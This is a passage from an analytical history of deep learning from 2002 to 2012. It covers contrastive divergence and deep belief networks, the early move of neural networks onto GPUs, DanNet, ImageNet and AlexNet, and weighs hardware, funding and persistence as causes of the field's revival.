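Here *wᵢⱼ* is the weight between pixel *i* and feature *j*, and *aᵢ* and *bⱼ* set how readily each unit switches on by itself. The probability of a combination is proportional to e^(−E), so combinations with lower energy are more probable. If *wᵢⱼ* is large and positive, combinations in which pixel *i* and feature *j* are both on become more probable.

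Given an image, it is easy to work out the hidden units. Feature *j* switches on with probability

p(hⱼ = 1) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), where x = bⱼ + Σ vᵢwᵢⱼ

The same formula works in the other direction, from features to pixels.

The hard part is learning the weights. To make the training images more probable, the computer should change each weight by

Δwᵢⱼ = ε(⟨vᵢhⱼ⟩data − ⟨vᵢhⱼ⟩model)

The first term in brackets is how often pixel *i* and feature *j* are on together when the machine is given real images. The second is how often they are on together when the machine runs freely and produces its own images. The number ε sets the size of the step. The second term takes a lot of computation, because the computer has to go back and forth between pixels and features many times before the result no longer depends on where it started.

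Hinton's shortcut, which he published in 2002, was to go back and forth only once. He called it contrastive divergence, and it works like this:

1. Set the visible units to a training image and switch the hidden units on or off at random, using the probabilities above.
2. Use those hidden units to reconstruct the image.
3. Work out the hidden units again from the reconstruction.
4. Change each weight by Δwᵢⱼ = ε(⟨vᵢhⱼ⟩data − ⟨vᵢhⱼ⟩reconstruction).

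Suppose a pixel and a feature are on together 60 per cent of the time with real images, but only 40 per cent with reconstructions. If ε is 0.1, the weight between them rises by 0.1 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.02, which makes them more likely to be on together next time. The weights stop changing when the reconstructions have the same statistics as the real images. The shortcut doesn't follow the exact rule, but it usually worked well enough.

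A deep belief network is a stack of these machines. The 2006 network took 784 pixels as input, and its first machine learned 500 features from them. The computer then froze the first machine's weights, passed all the images through it, and used the resulting features as input to a second machine, which learned 500 features of those features. A third machine, with 2,000 hidden units, received the second set of features together with ten units for the digit labels. To read a new digit, the computer passed the image up through the layers and found which label fitted best.

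After the team trained each layer separately, the network misread 2.49 per cent of the MNIST test digits. The team then fine-tuned all the layers together. In an upward pass, the computer worked out the features of a real image and adjusted the downward weights to reconstruct each layer from the one above. In a downward pass, it generated an image from the top and adjusted the upward weights to recover the features that had produced it. Fine-tuning halved the error to 1.25 per cent, and training took about a week in all.

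In *Reducing the Dimensionality of Data with Neural Networks*, published the same year, Hinton and Ruslan Salakhutdinov fine-tuned a similar network with ordinary backpropagation instead, and got slightly better results. Pre-training on unlabelled data followed by backpropagation on labels became the usual method.

| Method | Errors on 10,000 MNIST test digits |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, then backpropagation | about 120 |
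| Deep belief network | 125 |
| Support vector machine | 140 |
| Backpropagation alone | 151 |
| Copying the label of the most similar training image | 280 |

None of these methods used information about which pixels are neighbours. The deep belief network misclassified 15 fewer of the 10,000 digits than the support vector machine, a difference that could easily be luck. Another support vector machine, from the 1990s, made only 110 errors, but its images had been straightened first.

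The deep belief network's result was also far from the best on MNIST. In 2003 Patrice Simard, Dave Steinkraus and John Platt of Microsoft had trained a convolutional network that made about 40 errors. They used plain backpropagation and added distorted copies of the training digits to imitate the natural variation in handwriting. The comparison isn't fair, since the Microsoft team built in knowledge about images, but their network was still the better choice in 2006 for simply reading digits.

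### Why a small improvement changed minds

The deep belief network impressed people because it was deep and could be trained at all. Hinton, Osindero and Teh also showed that, under certain conditions, adding a layer can improve a lower bound on the probability that the model gives to the training data. Their network did not meet those conditions, and a better model of the images would not necessarily be better at recognising digits. Still, the result gave researchers a reason to expect that more layers would help.

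Bengio's group in Montreal and LeCun's in New York, also in the CIFAR programme, soon reported similar methods. Bengio and three colleagues reported the more informative experiment in *Greedy Layer-Wise Training of Deep Networks*. On MNIST, a network with one hidden layer and no pre-training misread 1.9 per cent of the test digits, and a deeper network, also without pre-training, misread 2.4 per cent. Pre-training cut the deeper network's error to 1.2 per cent. The experiment seemed to show why deep networks had disappointed people and how to fix them.

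Many people concluded that deep networks required pre-training. Researchers found in 2010 that this was wrong, but the mistake had been useful because it gave people a reason to try deep networks again. This is probably the best evidence from these years for the patience explanation. By the mid-2000s most researchers weren't running the experiments that could have changed their minds, and somebody had to produce a result that made those experiments look worthwhile.

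CIFAR seems to have contributed conversations, and perhaps encouragement, to work that others paid for. Hinton had developed contrastive divergence at the Gatsby unit in London and issued it as a technical report in 2000, four years before the programme began. The acknowledgements in the 2006 paper list Canada's research council, the Gatsby charity and the two funds that had paid for Hinton's computers, but mention CIFAR only as the source of his fellowship. They also include thanks for helpful discussions to LeCun, Sejnowski and Welling, who all belonged to the programme.

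Computing power also limited when anyone could have done this work. The 2006 network had about 1.7 million weights. Pre-training went through 44,000 images 30 times for each layer, and contrastive divergence takes about five multiplications per weight for each image, for a total of roughly 11 trillion multiplications. The workstation that trained the zip-code network in 1989 performed about 124,000 multiply-adds per second, so pre-training alone would have taken it nearly three years. Fine-tuning took far more passes and would have added decades. A researcher who had thought of the method in 1989 could have tried it only on very small networks, where it would have helped little.

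### The groups outside the programme

Several other groups were working on neural networks in these years, and most of them had no need of CIFAR's money.

| Group | Work | Who paid | Tie to the CIFAR programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDSIA, a research institute in Lugano, Switzerland | Networks that read handwriting and recognise speech | Mainly Swiss public funds | None at the time |
| Microsoft (Simard, Kumar Chellapilla) | Convolutional networks that read documents | Microsoft | None, but Simard had worked with LeCun at Bell Labs |
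| Sven Behnke, at Freiburg and from 2008 at Bonn | Layered networks for images | German universities and public grants | None |
| Ng's group at Stanford | Deep belief networks for images and sound | Mainly American public grants | Ng was a member |
| NEC's laboratory in Princeton | Networks for language and images | NEC, a Japanese electronics company | None formal, but LeCun had worked there |
| DARPA, as a funder | Robot vision, then a programme named Deep Learning from 2009 | The American military | Paid LeCun's and Ng's groups, among others |

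Like AT&T before them, the companies paid because they wanted products or expertise. Platt, who helped build Microsoft's convolutional network, had also invented the standard procedure for training support vector machines. He knew that rival method thoroughly and still thought a neural network was worth trying on images.

Something similar happened at NEC, where in 2008 Ronan Collobert and Jason Weston trained a single network to do several language tasks at once, such as finding the names of people and places in a sentence. Both had previously worked on support vector machines, so researchers could move from kernel methods to neural networks without a CIFAR summer school. But these newcomers still had links to researchers who had persisted with neural networks. They built on a way of representing words that Bengio's group had developed a few years earlier, and Léon Bottou, LeCun's old collaborator,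 was their colleague.

DARPA, a military agency with practical aims, was backing deep learning in 2009, three years before AlexNet. This complicates the account in which Canadian patience alone kept the field going. But DARPA's support isn't independent confirmation, because the agency could already see the results of 2006, and some of its money went to people CIFAR was already supporting.

IDSIA is the strongest evidence that the field could survive without CIFAR. Its recurrent networks, which read along a line of handwriting and carried information forward from one position to the next, won the three handwriting contests of 2009. They came out of work by Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber in the 1990s, and they learned by a form of backpropagation, without pre-training. IDSIA would almost certainly have won those contests even if CIFAR had turned down Hinton's proposal in 2004. But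 its success doesn't show that persistence was unnecessary, because Schmidhuber and his students were as stubborn as Hinton.

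## 2004 to 2013: neural networks move to graphics processors

Shortly before CIFAR's programme began, two teams independently worked out how to run a neural network on a graphics card. Dave Steinkraus, Ian Buck and Patrice Simard of Microsoft applied for a patent, *System and method for accelerating and optimizing the processing of machine learning*, with a priority date of 9 December 2003. Four weeks later, Kyoung-Su Oh and Keechul Jung of Soongsil University in Seoul sent a short article on the same idea to a journal. By 2011 at least half a dozen other groups had done something similar.

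### Why a GPU suits a neural network

Every neuron in a layer does the same kind of sum. As Oh and Jung (2004), in *GPU implementation of neural networks*, pointed out, a computer that collects many inputs before it starts can therefore do the whole layer as one matrix multiplication:

R = s(WX + B)

W is a table with one row of weights per neuron, and X has one column per image. B holds each neuron's constant, and s is the S-shaped function. With 1,000 inputs, 1,000 neurons and 1,000 images, WX has a million entries, each the sum of 1,000 products. A GPU can work on hundreds of these entries at once.

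Collecting images also eases the memory problem that slowed ordinary processors, because the computer can use each weight 1,000 times after fetching it once.

GPUs depend on this reuse. Scherer and Behnke (2009), in *Accelerating Large-scale Convolutional Neural Networks with Parallel Graphics Multiprocessors*, used a gaming card with 240 processors and a peak speed of 1,063 billion operations per second. The card could read 159 billion bytes per second from its own memory. A multiply-add is two operations and takes in two numbers of four bytes each, so if every number came fresh from memory:

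159 billion ÷ 8 ≈ 20 billion multiply-adds per second, or 40 billion operations

That is less than 4 per cent of the peak. To get close to the peak, a program has to use each number at least twenty times after fetching it. This is easier because each group of eight processors on the card has its own small, fast memory. The processors can load a piece of W and a piece of X into it and work through all the combinations before fetching more.

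Moving data from the computer to the card is slower still. Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009), in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, report that multiplying two tables of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers took about 20 milliseconds, and that arithmetic accounted for only 0.5 per cent of this. That share must be too low, since the multiplication requires two billion operations, which would take about 2 milliseconds even at the card's peak speed. Moving data would therefore have taken up to nine-tenths of the time, not nearly all of it. Keeping the weights on the card throughout training and sending the images over in large batches reduces this delay.

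### What CUDA changed

Early programmers had to express these calculations as drawing operations. Oh and Jung stored the matrices W and X as two images and had the graphics card draw a rectangle over the whole screen. The colour of each pixel was the sum of products for one row of W and one column of X.

Training a network on a graphics processor was harder than running a finished one. In *Using GPUs for Machine Learning Algorithms* (2005), Steinkraus, Buck and Simard needed about twenty small drawing programs for one training step. The program for one pixel couldn't pass results to its neighbours, so even adding up a row of numbers took several rounds of drawing. One of their two graphics cards also rounded numbers too coarsely to register small weight changes, and networks trained on it made about twice as many errors.

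CUDA let programmers write functions in a version of C and run them on the card in thousands of parallel threads. Programmers could also choose what to store in the fast shared memory. Jung's group switched to CUDA in *Neural Network Implementation using CUDA and OpenMP* (2008), which lists the need to master graphics languages as a drawback of the old method.

Buck moved from Stanford to Nvidia and led the development of CUDA, so at least one of the people who opened graphics processors to general use already knew that neural networks could run on them. The fit between the two was therefore slightly less accidental than the lottery claim suggests, although gamers still paid for the chips.

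### The ports

Steinkraus and colleagues wrote that using special hardware for machine learning "typically ends up in disaster because of cost, obsolescence, and poor software". One of them had been through several such failures, including some with analog chips. A top graphics card, by contrast, cost $200 to $500, and the researchers expected each new generation of cards to run the same program faster.

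At first the gains over well-tuned code on an ordinary processor were small. Their GPU trained a network up to 3.3 times as fast as their ordinary program did, but a library of carefully tuned routines made the ordinary processor 2.2 times as fast. Kumar Chellapilla, Sidd Puri and Simard got similar results in *High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Document Processing* (2006). They copied the image patch under each filter position into a column of a table, which also turned convolution into a matrix multiplication. This made the ordinary processor 2.4 to 3.0 times as fast, and the GPU did only slightly better.

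By 2009, graphics processors gave neural network researchers a large speed advantage. In *Convolutional Neural Networks for Object Classification in CUDA*, Krizhevsky (2009), at Toronto, used one to speed up the main calculation in a convolutional network by more than 100 times. Scherer and Behnke did the same in Bonn.

| Team | Task | Speed-up | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oh and Jung, Seoul, 2004 | Running a text detector | about 20 | An ordinary processor |
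| Steinkraus and colleagues, Microsoft, 2005 | Training a plain network on digits | up to 3.3 | An ordinary processor, without tuned routines |
| Chellapilla, Puri and Simard, Microsoft, 2006 | Convolutional networks for characters | 3.1 to 4.1 | An ordinary processor, without tuned routines |
| Krizhevsky, Toronto, 2009 | Convolutions on small photographs | 125 to 150 | An ordinary processor |
| Raina and colleagues, Stanford, 2009 | Pre-training deep belief networks | 9 to 73 | Two cores with tuned routines |
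| Scherer and Behnke, Bonn, 2009 | Training convolutional networks | 95 to 115 | One core |

The Stanford and Bonn figures differ partly because they were measured against different baselines. The Bonn figure would probably have been less than half as large if the baseline had used two cores and tuned routines.

Several of these teams worked without knowing about the others. Krizhevsky, a student of Hinton's, had found no other program for the convolutions he needed, and had only heard from LeCun that students at the University of California, Irvine, claimed a hundredfold gain. Scherer and Behnke cite no earlier GPU version. Raina's team, however, knew of Microsoft's work. *Implementing NN on GPU* (Gauntt, 2010) lists further early attempts, and *Performance and Scalability of GPU-Based Convolutional Neural Networks* (Strigl, Kofler and Podlipnig, 2010) came from a group in Innsbruck that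 specialised in parallel computing rather than neural networks. So many people had the same idea that losing any one of them would have caused almost no delay.

Krizhevsky's first GPU network trained in about 20 minutes, but it put only 58 per cent of its test photographs in the right category out of ten. He had already reached 65 per cent with other methods. The short training time let him try again 20 minutes later.

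GPUs also influenced the networks' design. Krizhevsky's filters would have produced a grid of 33 by 33 results, but he cut it to 32 by 32 because GPUs work best with numbers like 32. Scherer and Behnke merged two kinds of layer to save memory, and they chose filters of 8 by 8 pixels partly because the 64 weights fitted neatly onto 64 threads. Something like a hardware lottery clearly affected which network designs were chosen, but it is harder to tell whether GPUs favoured neural networks over other methods.

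### What other methods gained

Raina and colleagues tried two methods on the same graphics card, and their results look like good evidence for the lottery claim. Deep belief networks ran up to 73 times faster than on a dual-core processor, while sparse coding ran only 5 to 15 times faster.

Sparse coding describes each image as a combination of a few building blocks, such as the pen strokes in a handwritten letter:

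x ≈ a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …

Here *x* is the image, the *b*s are building blocks that the computer learns from unlabelled images, and most of the *a*s are zero. Training alternates between finding the *a*s for each image and improving the *b*s. Existing programs for finding the *a*s were poorly suited to the GPU, so the team invented a new procedure. Each thread finds the best value of one *a* with the others held fixed, and the computer then takes a step in the combined direction.

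The gain depended on how many of the *a*s were zero. When about 10 per cent were non-zero, the dual-core processor took 854 seconds and the GPU took 56. At 3 per cent, the processor took 191 seconds and the GPU 37. The older program seems to have saved much more work than the GPU procedure when most values were zero. The GPU was also only about 10 times as fast when each hidden unit was connected to just a small patch of the image, because it had to do many small multiplications instead of a few large ones. The chip therefore favoured methods that do the same calculation on everything over methods that save work by leaving out values or connections.

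Comparing the 73-fold speedup with the 5- to 15-fold speedups is still misleading, because the models differed in size. The sparse coding model had 1,024 inputs and 1,024 building blocks, or about a million weights, while the deep belief layer that ran 73 times faster had 45 million. Deep belief layers with 0.6 million and 4.2 million weights ran 13 and 16 times faster, close to the best speedup for sparse coding.

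The large layers also gained more mainly because the ordinary processor did badly on them. Raina and colleagues timed each machine on a million training examples:

| Weights in the layer | Dual-core processor | GPU | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 million | 497 s | 38.6 s | 12.9 |
| 4.2 million | 2,987 s | 184 s | 16.2 |
| 36.9 million | 93,586 s | 1,376 s | 68.0 |
| 45.1 million | 125,381 s | 1,726 s | 72.6 |

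As the network grew from 4.2 to 36.9 million weights, the processor's time per weight rose 3.6-fold, while the GPU's fell by 15 per cent. If the processor's time per weight had stayed the same, the speed-up would have been about 19-fold. The reason for the larger speed-up made no practical difference to somebody who wanted a large network. The team could now train a deep belief network with about 100 million weights in around a day, whereas the largest earlier one they listed had 3.8 million.

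Support vector machines, the main rival to neural networks, also did well on GPUs. In 2008 Bryan Catanzaro, Narayanan Sundaram and Kurt Keutzer of Berkeley reported training them 9 to 35 times faster than a standard program on an ordinary processor. Classifying new examples was 81 to 138 times faster than with the standard program, but only 5 to 24 times faster than with the team's own program for ordinary processors. In 2005 Steinkraus and colleagues had ruled out support vector machines for GPUs because they needed too much access to memory. A group in Hyderabad found an even larger gain for Parzen windows, a simple method that compares a new example with every stored one and gives more weight to those most like it. On a $400 card it ran more than 300 times faster, compared with about 100 times for a neural network.

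These figures count against the idea that GPUs sped up neural networks but not rival methods. However, the same speed-up helps some methods more than others. A neural network's training time grows roughly in proportion to the number of examples, so a chip that is 35 times faster allows 35 times as much data. The training time of a kernel method that compares every pair of examples grows with the square of their number, so the same chip allows only about six times as much data, since 6 × 6 = 36. Any cheap, fast machine would have given neural networks this advantage over kernel methods, which supports the threshold claim.

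The lottery claim is more convincing for linear support vector machines, which don't compare pairs of examples. Raina and colleagues explain that ordinary processors can split the training of such linear models by each taking some of the examples and combining the results at the end. Training deep belief networks is harder to split because each weight change depends on the one before. If cheap computing had come only as more ordinary processors, it would have been easier to use for linear methods than for deep belief networks.

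### Plain backpropagation on a graphics card

Raina's team used the GPU to speed up pre-training, which most people then thought deep networks required. In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (2010), Cireşan, Meier and colleagues in Lugano asked whether pre-training was necessary. They trained plain networks by ordinary backpropagation, without filters or pre-training.

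Before each training pass, the computer applied new distortions to all 60,000 MNIST training digits. It stretched them, warped them to imitate an unsteady hand, and rotated or slanted them by up to 15 degrees. For ones and sevens, which are easy to confuse, the limit was 7.5 degrees. The network therefore hardly ever received the same image twice and couldn't just memorise the training set.

The GPU was 40 times as fast as an ordinary processor at the main calculations. The last column of this table shows the training times multiplied by 40, so it is only a rough guide.

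| Hidden layers | Weights | Errors on 10,000 test digits | Time on the GPU | Time on an ordinary processor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 million | 49 | 23 hours | 39 days |
| 3 | 3.3 million | 46 | 44 hours | 74 days |
| 4 | 6.7 million | 41 | 67 hours | 111 days |
| 5 | 12.1 million | 35 | 115 hours | 191 days |
| 9 | 8.9 million | 44 | 108 hours | 180 days |

The best network made 35 errors, compared with 39 for a pre-trained convolutional network from LeCun's group and 40 for Simard's 2003 network. A difference of four errors could easily be luck, though Cireşan and colleagues call their result significantly better. The important result is that a plain network with five hidden layers did as well as anything else.

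The shrinking error signal should have made this difficult. Part of the answer is probably the neuron's function, which the team took from LeCun's work of the 1990s:

y = 1.7159 tanh(0.6666a)

The slope of the scaled tanh function can reach 1.7159 × 0.6666 ≈ 1.14, well above the logistic function's maximum of 1/4, so the signal can pass back through several layers without shrinking. Longer training is the other part of the explanation.

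Deep networks could therefore do without pre-training. But the comparison with the deep belief network, which made 125 errors, isn't fair, because Hinton's team hadn't used distorted images. In 2003 Simard's group had used distortion to get a plain network with one hidden layer down to 70 errors, about half as many as backpropagation usually made without it. Cireşan and colleagues also thought pre-training was promising when there were few training examples.

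A more modest version of the experiment would have taken little computing. The team's networks got below 100 errors in less than two hours on the GPU, equivalent to about three days on an ordinary 2008 processor. A 2006 processor was slower, but the deep belief network had itself taken a week. Simard's distortions had been in print since 2003. Somebody could therefore have beaten the deep belief network in 2006 with an ordinary computer and backpropagation, but as far as Cireşan and colleagues could tell, nobody had published an attempt.

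Their two reasons are that large networks took weeks or months to train and that deep networks had looked no better than shallow ones in early tests. These problems reinforced each other, because few people will tie up a computer for half a year to test an idea that already seems to have failed. With a GPU, the full experiment took five days, so trying it required less patience.

The team concluded that progress in hardware "may be more important than advances in algorithms and software", but its result also depended on distorting the training images, a technique rather than a hardware improvement.

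### DanNet

In January 2011 the same group described a convolutional network for GPUs, later called DanNet after Dan Cireşan. In *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2011) report that it ran 10 to 60 times faster than on an ordinary processor and needed no pre-training. The Swiss innovation agency had partly funded the work through a project on filling in forms, so the funding is a poor example of patient support for an unpopular theory.

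DanNet used max-pooling, an idea then almost twenty years old, which divides a filter's results into small squares and keeps only the largest number in each. The output shows that a feature is present but not exactly where, so a small shift in the image matters less.

The network equalled the group's own record on MNIST and narrowly beat the records on two harder sets of images. On NORB, a set of stereo photographs of objects, it misclassified 2.53 per cent, compared with 2.87 per cent for a network from Behnke's group. Error rates for identical networks with different starting weights ranged from 1.72 to 3.69 per cent, so the improvement may not mean much. On CIFAR-10 it misclassified 19.51 per cent. With many layers and a GPU, it gained less than one percentage point on the previous record of 20.40 per cent, which Ng's group at Stanford had set with a much simpler method, a single layer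 of features learned without labels.

The GPU did more to improve the experiments. Cireşan and colleagues trained the NORB network 100 times from different starting weights, making five passes through the data each time. A pass took 35 minutes on a GPU and more than 35 hours on an ordinary processor. The 100 runs would have taken about 12 days on one GPU and two years on one ordinary processor. Most researchers in the 1990s had to judge a design from one or two runs, and might have rejected a good design because a run happened to score 3.69.

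On CIFAR-10, which has only 50,000 training photographs, the main limit on accuracy was now the amount of data rather than computing. Shifting the training images at random by up to 5 per cent, an easy way to get more data, reduced the error from 28.87 to 20.26 per cent. Going from 100 filters per layer to 400 then reduced it only to 19.54 per cent, and made each pass take eight times as long.

Later in 2011 a committee of these networks, which averaged its members' answers, won a traffic-sign recognition contest in San Jose. *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* calls this the first time a program had beaten people at visual recognition in a controlled contest. Schmidhuber, who wrote that history, helped to build DanNet, but the contest's organisers supplied the human error rate of 1.19 per cent. Raschka observes in *What are the first successful convolutional neural networks trained on a GPU?*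 that people usually credit AlexNet with being first, although DanNet came a year earlier. IDSIA had the method and the hardware without help from CIFAR, but it had not yet tried them on a million photographs.

### Sixteen thousand cores or twelve GPUs

Le, Ranzato and colleagues at Google trained a network with a billion connections without GPUs (*Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, 2011). They used 1,000 machines with a total of 16,000 processor cores for three days. From 10 million unlabelled images, the network developed a neuron that responded to faces and others that responded to cats and human bodies. After further training with labels, it correctly classified 15.8 per cent of ImageNet photographs into 22,000 categories, a 70 per cent relative improvement on the previous record.

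In *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* (2013), Coates, Huval and colleagues repeated part of this work at Stanford in a couple of days, using three machines. Ng worked on both projects. Catanzaro, who had put support vector machines on GPUs in 2008, was by then at Nvidia and joined the Stanford project. The best neuron in the Stanford network could tell faces from other images with 88 per cent accuracy, compared with 65 per cent for guessing. The team did not repeat the test with 22,000 categories.

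Hooker uses these two experiments to illustrate how much GPUs mattered, but incorrectly describes the Stanford system as two CPU cores and four GPUs. Each of the three machines had four GPUs and two quad-core processors, for a total of 12 GPUs and 24 CPU cores. Her point still holds, since 12 GPUs are far fewer than 16,000 cores.

The GPUs can't account for the whole difference, though. Google used 48,000 core-days and Stanford about 24 GPU-days, so each GPU replaced roughly 2,000 cores. The speed-ups measured in 2009 were at most 150-fold. Google's machines probably spent much of their time waiting for one another. Coates and colleagues calculate that sending 250 million weights over an ordinary network connection takes at least 8 seconds, while a GPU computes the weight changes for an image in milliseconds. They bought special connections that could send the same weights in about a seventh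 of a second. They also rearranged the neurons into blocks that shared the same inputs, because their original program ran at less than a third of the chip's peak speed.

Google had already achieved this result without GPUs, but GPUs lowered the cost enough to make it possible for most researchers. A university group could buy three machines but not a thousand. Without GPUs, research on very large networks would probably have moved into a few rich companies sooner, and researchers would first have had to persuade those companies to pay for it.

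With 16 machines, the Stanford team also trained a network with 11 billion weights, more than six times as many as in its smaller one. The larger network was worse at recognising all three kinds of object the team tested. Its best neuron for faces scored 86.5 per cent, compared with 88.2 per cent in the smaller network. Computing power no longer limited the team's work on learning without labels, and Coates and colleagues concluded that they might need new algorithms to make use of networks that size.

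## 2009 to 2014: ImageNet, speech recognition and the comparison with rival methods

By 2011 a research group could buy the computing power for a large neural network in a computer shop. Labelled photographs were harder to get. The largest collection came from Fei-Fei Li, who started ImageNet in 2007 as a new professor at Princeton and was not thinking about neural networks or GPUs. As a doctoral student she had collected 9,000 photographs in 101 categories and found that vision programs did better with larger and more varied training data. She wanted ImageNet to cover nearly everything, and took its categories from WordNet, a database of English words. After she removed verbs, adjectives and abstract nouns, about 22,000 entries remained.

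Search engines could supply candidate photographs, but somebody had to check each one. Understanding AI reports that Li and her student Jia Deng first planned to hire undergraduates, but calculated that the job would take more than 18 years. They instead used Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for small payments, and finished in about two years. Three people looked at each of the 14 million photographs in the final set. If each look took two seconds, the checking took about 23,000 hours, more than 50 times the estimate for CIFAR-10.

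Flickr, the photo-sharing site that supplied many of ImageNet's pictures, opened in 2004, and Amazon launched Mechanical Turk in 2005. Researchers therefore could not have built ImageNet this way in the 1990s, even if they believed in neural networks.

Li's colleagues doubted that so much data would help. A mentor told her in 2007 that she had taken the idea "way too far". The project strained her budget, and in 2009 the organisers of a leading vision conference gave it a poster instead of a talk. In 2022 she told VentureBeat that "hardly anybody supported" it. So the revival depended on at least one stubborn researcher with no stake in neural networks, though she had to persist for about five years rather than twenty.

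### A contest that vision researchers respected

To get people to use the data, Li turned part of it into the yearly ImageNet contest. The organisers gave every team the same training photographs, withheld the test labels and scored the answers on their own server. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* reports that the 2010 contest had 1,461,406 photographs in 1,000 categories, compared with 19,737 photographs in 20 categories in that year's PASCAL VOC, the contest it was modelled on.

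Each photograph has one official label, but many photographs show several things. If a picture labelled "dog" also shows a ball, a program that answers "ball" isn't really wrong, so programs had five guesses. The top-5 error is the share of photographs for which none of the five guesses matches the label. The stricter top-1 error counts only the first guess.

Eleven teams entered the ImageNet competition in 2010. Fewer entered in 2011, and the winner did only slightly better than the 2010 winner. Li began to wonder whether the critics had been right and the dataset was too difficult for existing methods.

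Most vision researchers did not expect neural networks to help. Jitendra Malik, a vision researcher at Berkeley, recalls in Communications of the ACM a joke that putting "neural networks" in a paper's title lowered its chances of acceptance at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Malik was also a sceptic, and told Hinton that vision researchers regarded MNIST and CIFAR as toys and would need to see results on the real-world datasets they used. He likes to think that this conversation helped to inspire AlexNet.

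He may be giving himself a little too much credit, but his advice explains why most vision researchers had not changed their minds by the end of 2011, even though neural networks had won contests in reading handwriting and recognising traffic signs. The researchers had some reason for doubt, because the best methods on MNIST differed by a few digits in 10,000, and a method that reads digits well may fail on photographs of 1,000 kinds of object.

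### What was in AlexNet

Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, describe a network with five convolutional layers and three fully connected ones, in which every neuron receives every output of the layer before. The input was a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. The sizes of the filters give the number of weights in each layer:

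| Layer | Contents | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 filters of 11 × 11 × 3 | 35,000 |
| 2 | 256 filters of 5 × 5 × 48 | 307,000 |
| 3 | 384 filters of 3 × 3 × 256 | 885,000 |
| 4 | 384 filters of 3 × 3 × 192 | 664,000 |
| 5 | 256 filters of 3 × 3 × 192 | 442,000 |
| 6 | 4,096 neurons | 37.7 million |
| 7 | 4,096 neurons | 16.8 million |
| 8 | 1,000 neurons, one per category | 4.1 million |

The third number in each filter's dimensions is how many values it reads at each position. In the first layer, these are the three colour values. The convolutional layers hold less than 4 per cent of the 61 million weights, but removing any one of the middle convolutional layers raised the top-1 error by about 2 percentage points.

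The network was too big for one Nvidia GTX 580, a gaming card with 3 gigabytes of memory, so the team split it across two. Each card held half of the filters, and the cards exchanged results only at certain layers. Filters in the second layer, for example, read only the 48 first-layer results on their own card, out of 96 in total. In every run, the first-layer filters on one card came to respond mostly to colour and those on the other mostly to edges.

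Training meant going through the 1.2 million photographs about 90 times, which took five to six days. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012), in slides with the same title as the paper, count 630 million connections. With the same assumption as for the 1989 zip-code network, that the backward pass costs twice as much as the forward pass:

630 million × 3 × 1.2 million × 90 ≈ 200 million billion multiply-adds

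This is about six million times as much arithmetic as the zip-code network needed. It would have taken about 50,000 years on the SUN workstation of 1989.

Several techniques made the network faster to train or more accurate.

- **Rectified linear units.** In a small test on CIFAR-10, a network of these neurons, which turn negative sums into zero, reached a given training error six times faster than one with the older S-shaped function.
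- **Dropout.** The team used it on the first two fully connected layers, with half of the neurons off at each step. This roughly doubled the number of steps.
- **Augmentation.** The computer cut a random 224 by 224 patch from each 256 by 256 photograph, sometimes mirrored it, and slightly changed its colours.
- **Response normalisation.** Filters at the same position competed, so that a strong response from one damped its neighbours.
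- **Overlapping pooling.** The small squares used for max-pooling overlapped a little.

The team measured what some of these were worth by leaving them out:

| Feature | Fall in top-1 error (points) | Fall in top-5 error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Second GPU, with twice the filters in most convolutional layers | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Response normalisation | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Averaging the answers for ten patches of each test photograph | 1.5 | 1.3 |
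| Colour changes | over 1 | not given |
| Overlapping pooling | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The top-5 gains add up to 4 points. Gains from separate techniques don't always add, but if these did, AlexNet would still have beaten its rivals comfortably without any of them. Dropout and the random patches may have mattered more. The team reports that the network overfitted substantially without them, learning peculiarities of the training photographs that didn't carry over to new ones, but gives no error rates for this. Without the patches, the team would have had to use a much smaller network.

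Rectified linear units mattered because they sped up training. If the sixfold gain also held for the large network, training it with the older neurons would have taken about a month. With hardware speeds doubling every two years, the same gain would have taken about five years to arrive through faster chips. Vinod Nair and Hinton had published their version in 2010, and LeCun's group had tried other unusual neurons in 2009. This work is better evidence for the patience explanation than the deep belief network is, because it came from people who had kept working on neural networks and it partly substituted for faster chips. A rich company could have got the same speedup by buying more GPUs, though.

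The main AlexNet experiments, in 2012, did not use pre-training on unlabelled data, the 2006 method that had helped bring people back to deep networks. The team, which included Hinton, still expected pre-training to help in future. It also expected better results "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets to become available". This is one of the clearest statements of the hardware explanation.

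### How far ahead it was

The cleanest comparison uses the 2010 contest data, because the organisers had released the test labels and everyone had the same photographs.

| Method, on the 2010 data | Top-1 error | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 winner, an average of six sparse-coding models | 47.1% | 28.2% |
| Best result published since, with hand-designed features | 45.7% | 25.7% |
| AlexNet | 37.5% | 17.0% |

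On about 150,000 test photographs, AlexNet made about 13,000 fewer mistakes than the best rival. Luck could explain most of the differences on MNIST, but not a gap this large.

In the 2012 contest, one network had an error rate of 18.2 per cent on the validation photographs, which the organisers provide for checking progress. Averaging five networks gave 16.4 per cent on the test photographs. The official winning figure was 15.3 per cent, but this slightly overstates the result, because two of the entry's seven networks had first trained on all 15 million photographs then in ImageNet. The runner-up also averaged several classifiers and had an error rate of 26.2 per cent, so the fair comparison is between 16.4 and 26.2 per cent.

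AlexNet's lead was larger on a version of ImageNet with 10,184 categories and 8.9 million photographs. With one more layer, it had a top-5 error of 40.9 per cent, compared with 60.9 per cent for the best published rival. This fits the threshold claim that neural networks should pull ahead as the data grows, but the task was also harder, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of more data.

Contestants all used the same data, but they could use different machines and build different kinds of knowledge into their programs. AlexNet's rivals started from hand-designed features, such as summaries of the directions of edges in small patches of an image, and trained a classifier on top. AlexNet learned its features and its classifier together. Its win was therefore evidence that learned features beat the hand-designed ones of 2012 at this scale. It did not show whether another way of learning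 features could have done as well with the same effort.

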